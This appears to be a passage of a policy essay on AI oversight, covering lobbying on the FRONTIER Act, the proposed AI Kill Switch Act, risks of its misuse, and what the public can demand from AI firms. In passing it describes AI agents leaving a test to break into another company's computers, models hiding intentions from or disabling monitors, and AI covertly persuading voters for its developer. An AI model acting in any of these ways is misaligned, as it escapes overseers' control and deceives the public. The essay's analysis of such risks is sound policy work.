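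Lobbyists may have more influence over details that few voters follow. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have required developers to be more open but barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that an outline of a revised bill, released on 19 November, would let stricter state laws stand. A voter who wanted "more transparency" might have supported either version, even though the July version could have blocked much of what California now plans.

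AI itself may become the most serious obstacle to limiting this power through public awareness. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A company that wanted to defeat a bill could therefore use AI to persuade every voter at once, more effectively than any lobbyist could. Anthropic runs enough agents on its main internal platform that the same number could hold 1.4 million half-hour conversations a day.

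Those conversations would matter only if people agreed to have them, and changing a firm political opinion may be much harder than obtaining a donation. Campaigners for stricter rules can use persuasive AI too, unless the most persuasive model is available only to its developer. In that case, the public would be judging the company's power while the company's AI argued in its favour, perhaps without people knowing.

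### A legal power to stop

Publicity alone can't shut down a dangerous system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down completely, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After determining that a serious incident had occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown.

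The company would have to obey as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records. Officials would then verify that it had complied, by inspecting its premises if necessary, and report to Congress. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though the request would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so a company of that size could choose to pay the fine for a while if it thought a few more weeks of research would secure its lead. The attorney general could also take the company to court, and a company that ignored a judge would face much more serious consequences.

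The bill has a large gap for self-improving AI. It excludes incidents in "structured testing", and it applies to companies through the systems they offer to others. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI could have argued that the secretary had no power to intervene, although officials could have replied that the agents left the test once they reached another company's computers. The secretary could change which companies and systems the law covers, but not which incidents.

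The bill also targets AI that disobeys. A model that hid its intentions from a monitor would count as an incident, which might cover some secret loyalties. But a model that openly obeyed a power-hungry chief executive would be doing what its developer intended. The secretary could act only after an incident, not merely because research was moving dangerously fast. The public might not learn much, because under the bill, freedom of information laws wouldn't cover the non-public information that companies submit.

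Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials probably could not use such a law quickly enough in a real emergency. He also fears that companies would do only what the government required instead of competing to be safer. The first objection is a good reason to rehearse shutdowns. The second applies to almost any safety rule, and competition had not produced adequate containment before July.

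### How officials could abuse that power

Chan and colleagues fear that a government could use such a power to favour one company. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department's export controls temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's new models about a month before Lieu introduced his bill. This doesn't prove favouritism, but it shows that the US government can restrict a single developer, so the danger isn't purely hypothetical.

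The Kill Switch Act lets a company appeal an order in court, but it offers much less protection when the secretary chooses not to give one. If agents at two companies disabled their monitors in the same week, the secretary could shut down one company's model and decide that the other incident was a harmless fault. The first company could appeal, but the bill gives nobody a way to challenge the decision to spare its rival. Congress would receive a report only on the first company.

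Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring a report to Congress on every serious incident, including those in which the secretary did nothing. Companies would already have to report the incidents, so this would add little work. Legislators could also make each order expire after a week or two unless a judge renewed it. Neither change would stop a determined president who controlled the secretary and Congress, but each would create a record that opponents could use.

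None of this is law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but based on Lau and colleagues' figures, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and about 31 more in the House to override a presidential veto.

### Does openness help rivals?

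Companies argue that openness helps their competitors, and Field and colleagues often heard the same from researchers. But the researchers were talking about access to the models, which rivals could use or copy. A company that publishes what share of its research AI leads reveals far less, because the figure doesn't show how the company reached that share.

Publishing even a bare number could make a race worse if a company that saw it was behind cut its safety tests to catch up. But companies also race when they don't know how far ahead their rivals are, and may assume the worst. According to the employees' letter, companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company is more likely to slow down if it can see that the others are slowing down too, and it can't see that if they hide their pace. The argument for secrecy is therefore fairly weak for figures on speed,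 oversight and who makes the decisions.

### What people can ask for

Journalists can ask Anthropic to publish the central estimate of its research speed-up in its next risk report, with the range around it. They can also ask Anthropic and OpenAI what share of planted flaws their human reviewers miss. If a company says it has never measured this, journalists can report that.

Legislators can demand METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. They can also improve the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the act and plans to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The full text should also say which decisions companies must reserve for people.

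Employees of AI companies can ask for the written list of what agents may do without approval, and for the names of any executives who are exempt from monitoring. More than a thousand of them have signed a joint letter, and they could use a second one to request this information from their own employers. People who work with AI elsewhere can ask for figures about their own jobs. A caseworker in a benefits office, for example, could ask how many minutes she has for each decision and how often staff reject the system's advice.

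A person who loses her housing benefit can ask the benefits office for the instructions it gave the AI system and for the refusal rates before and after it last changed models. If refusals doubled in the week the new model arrived, she has evidence to use in an appeal or take to a reporter or her city council representative.
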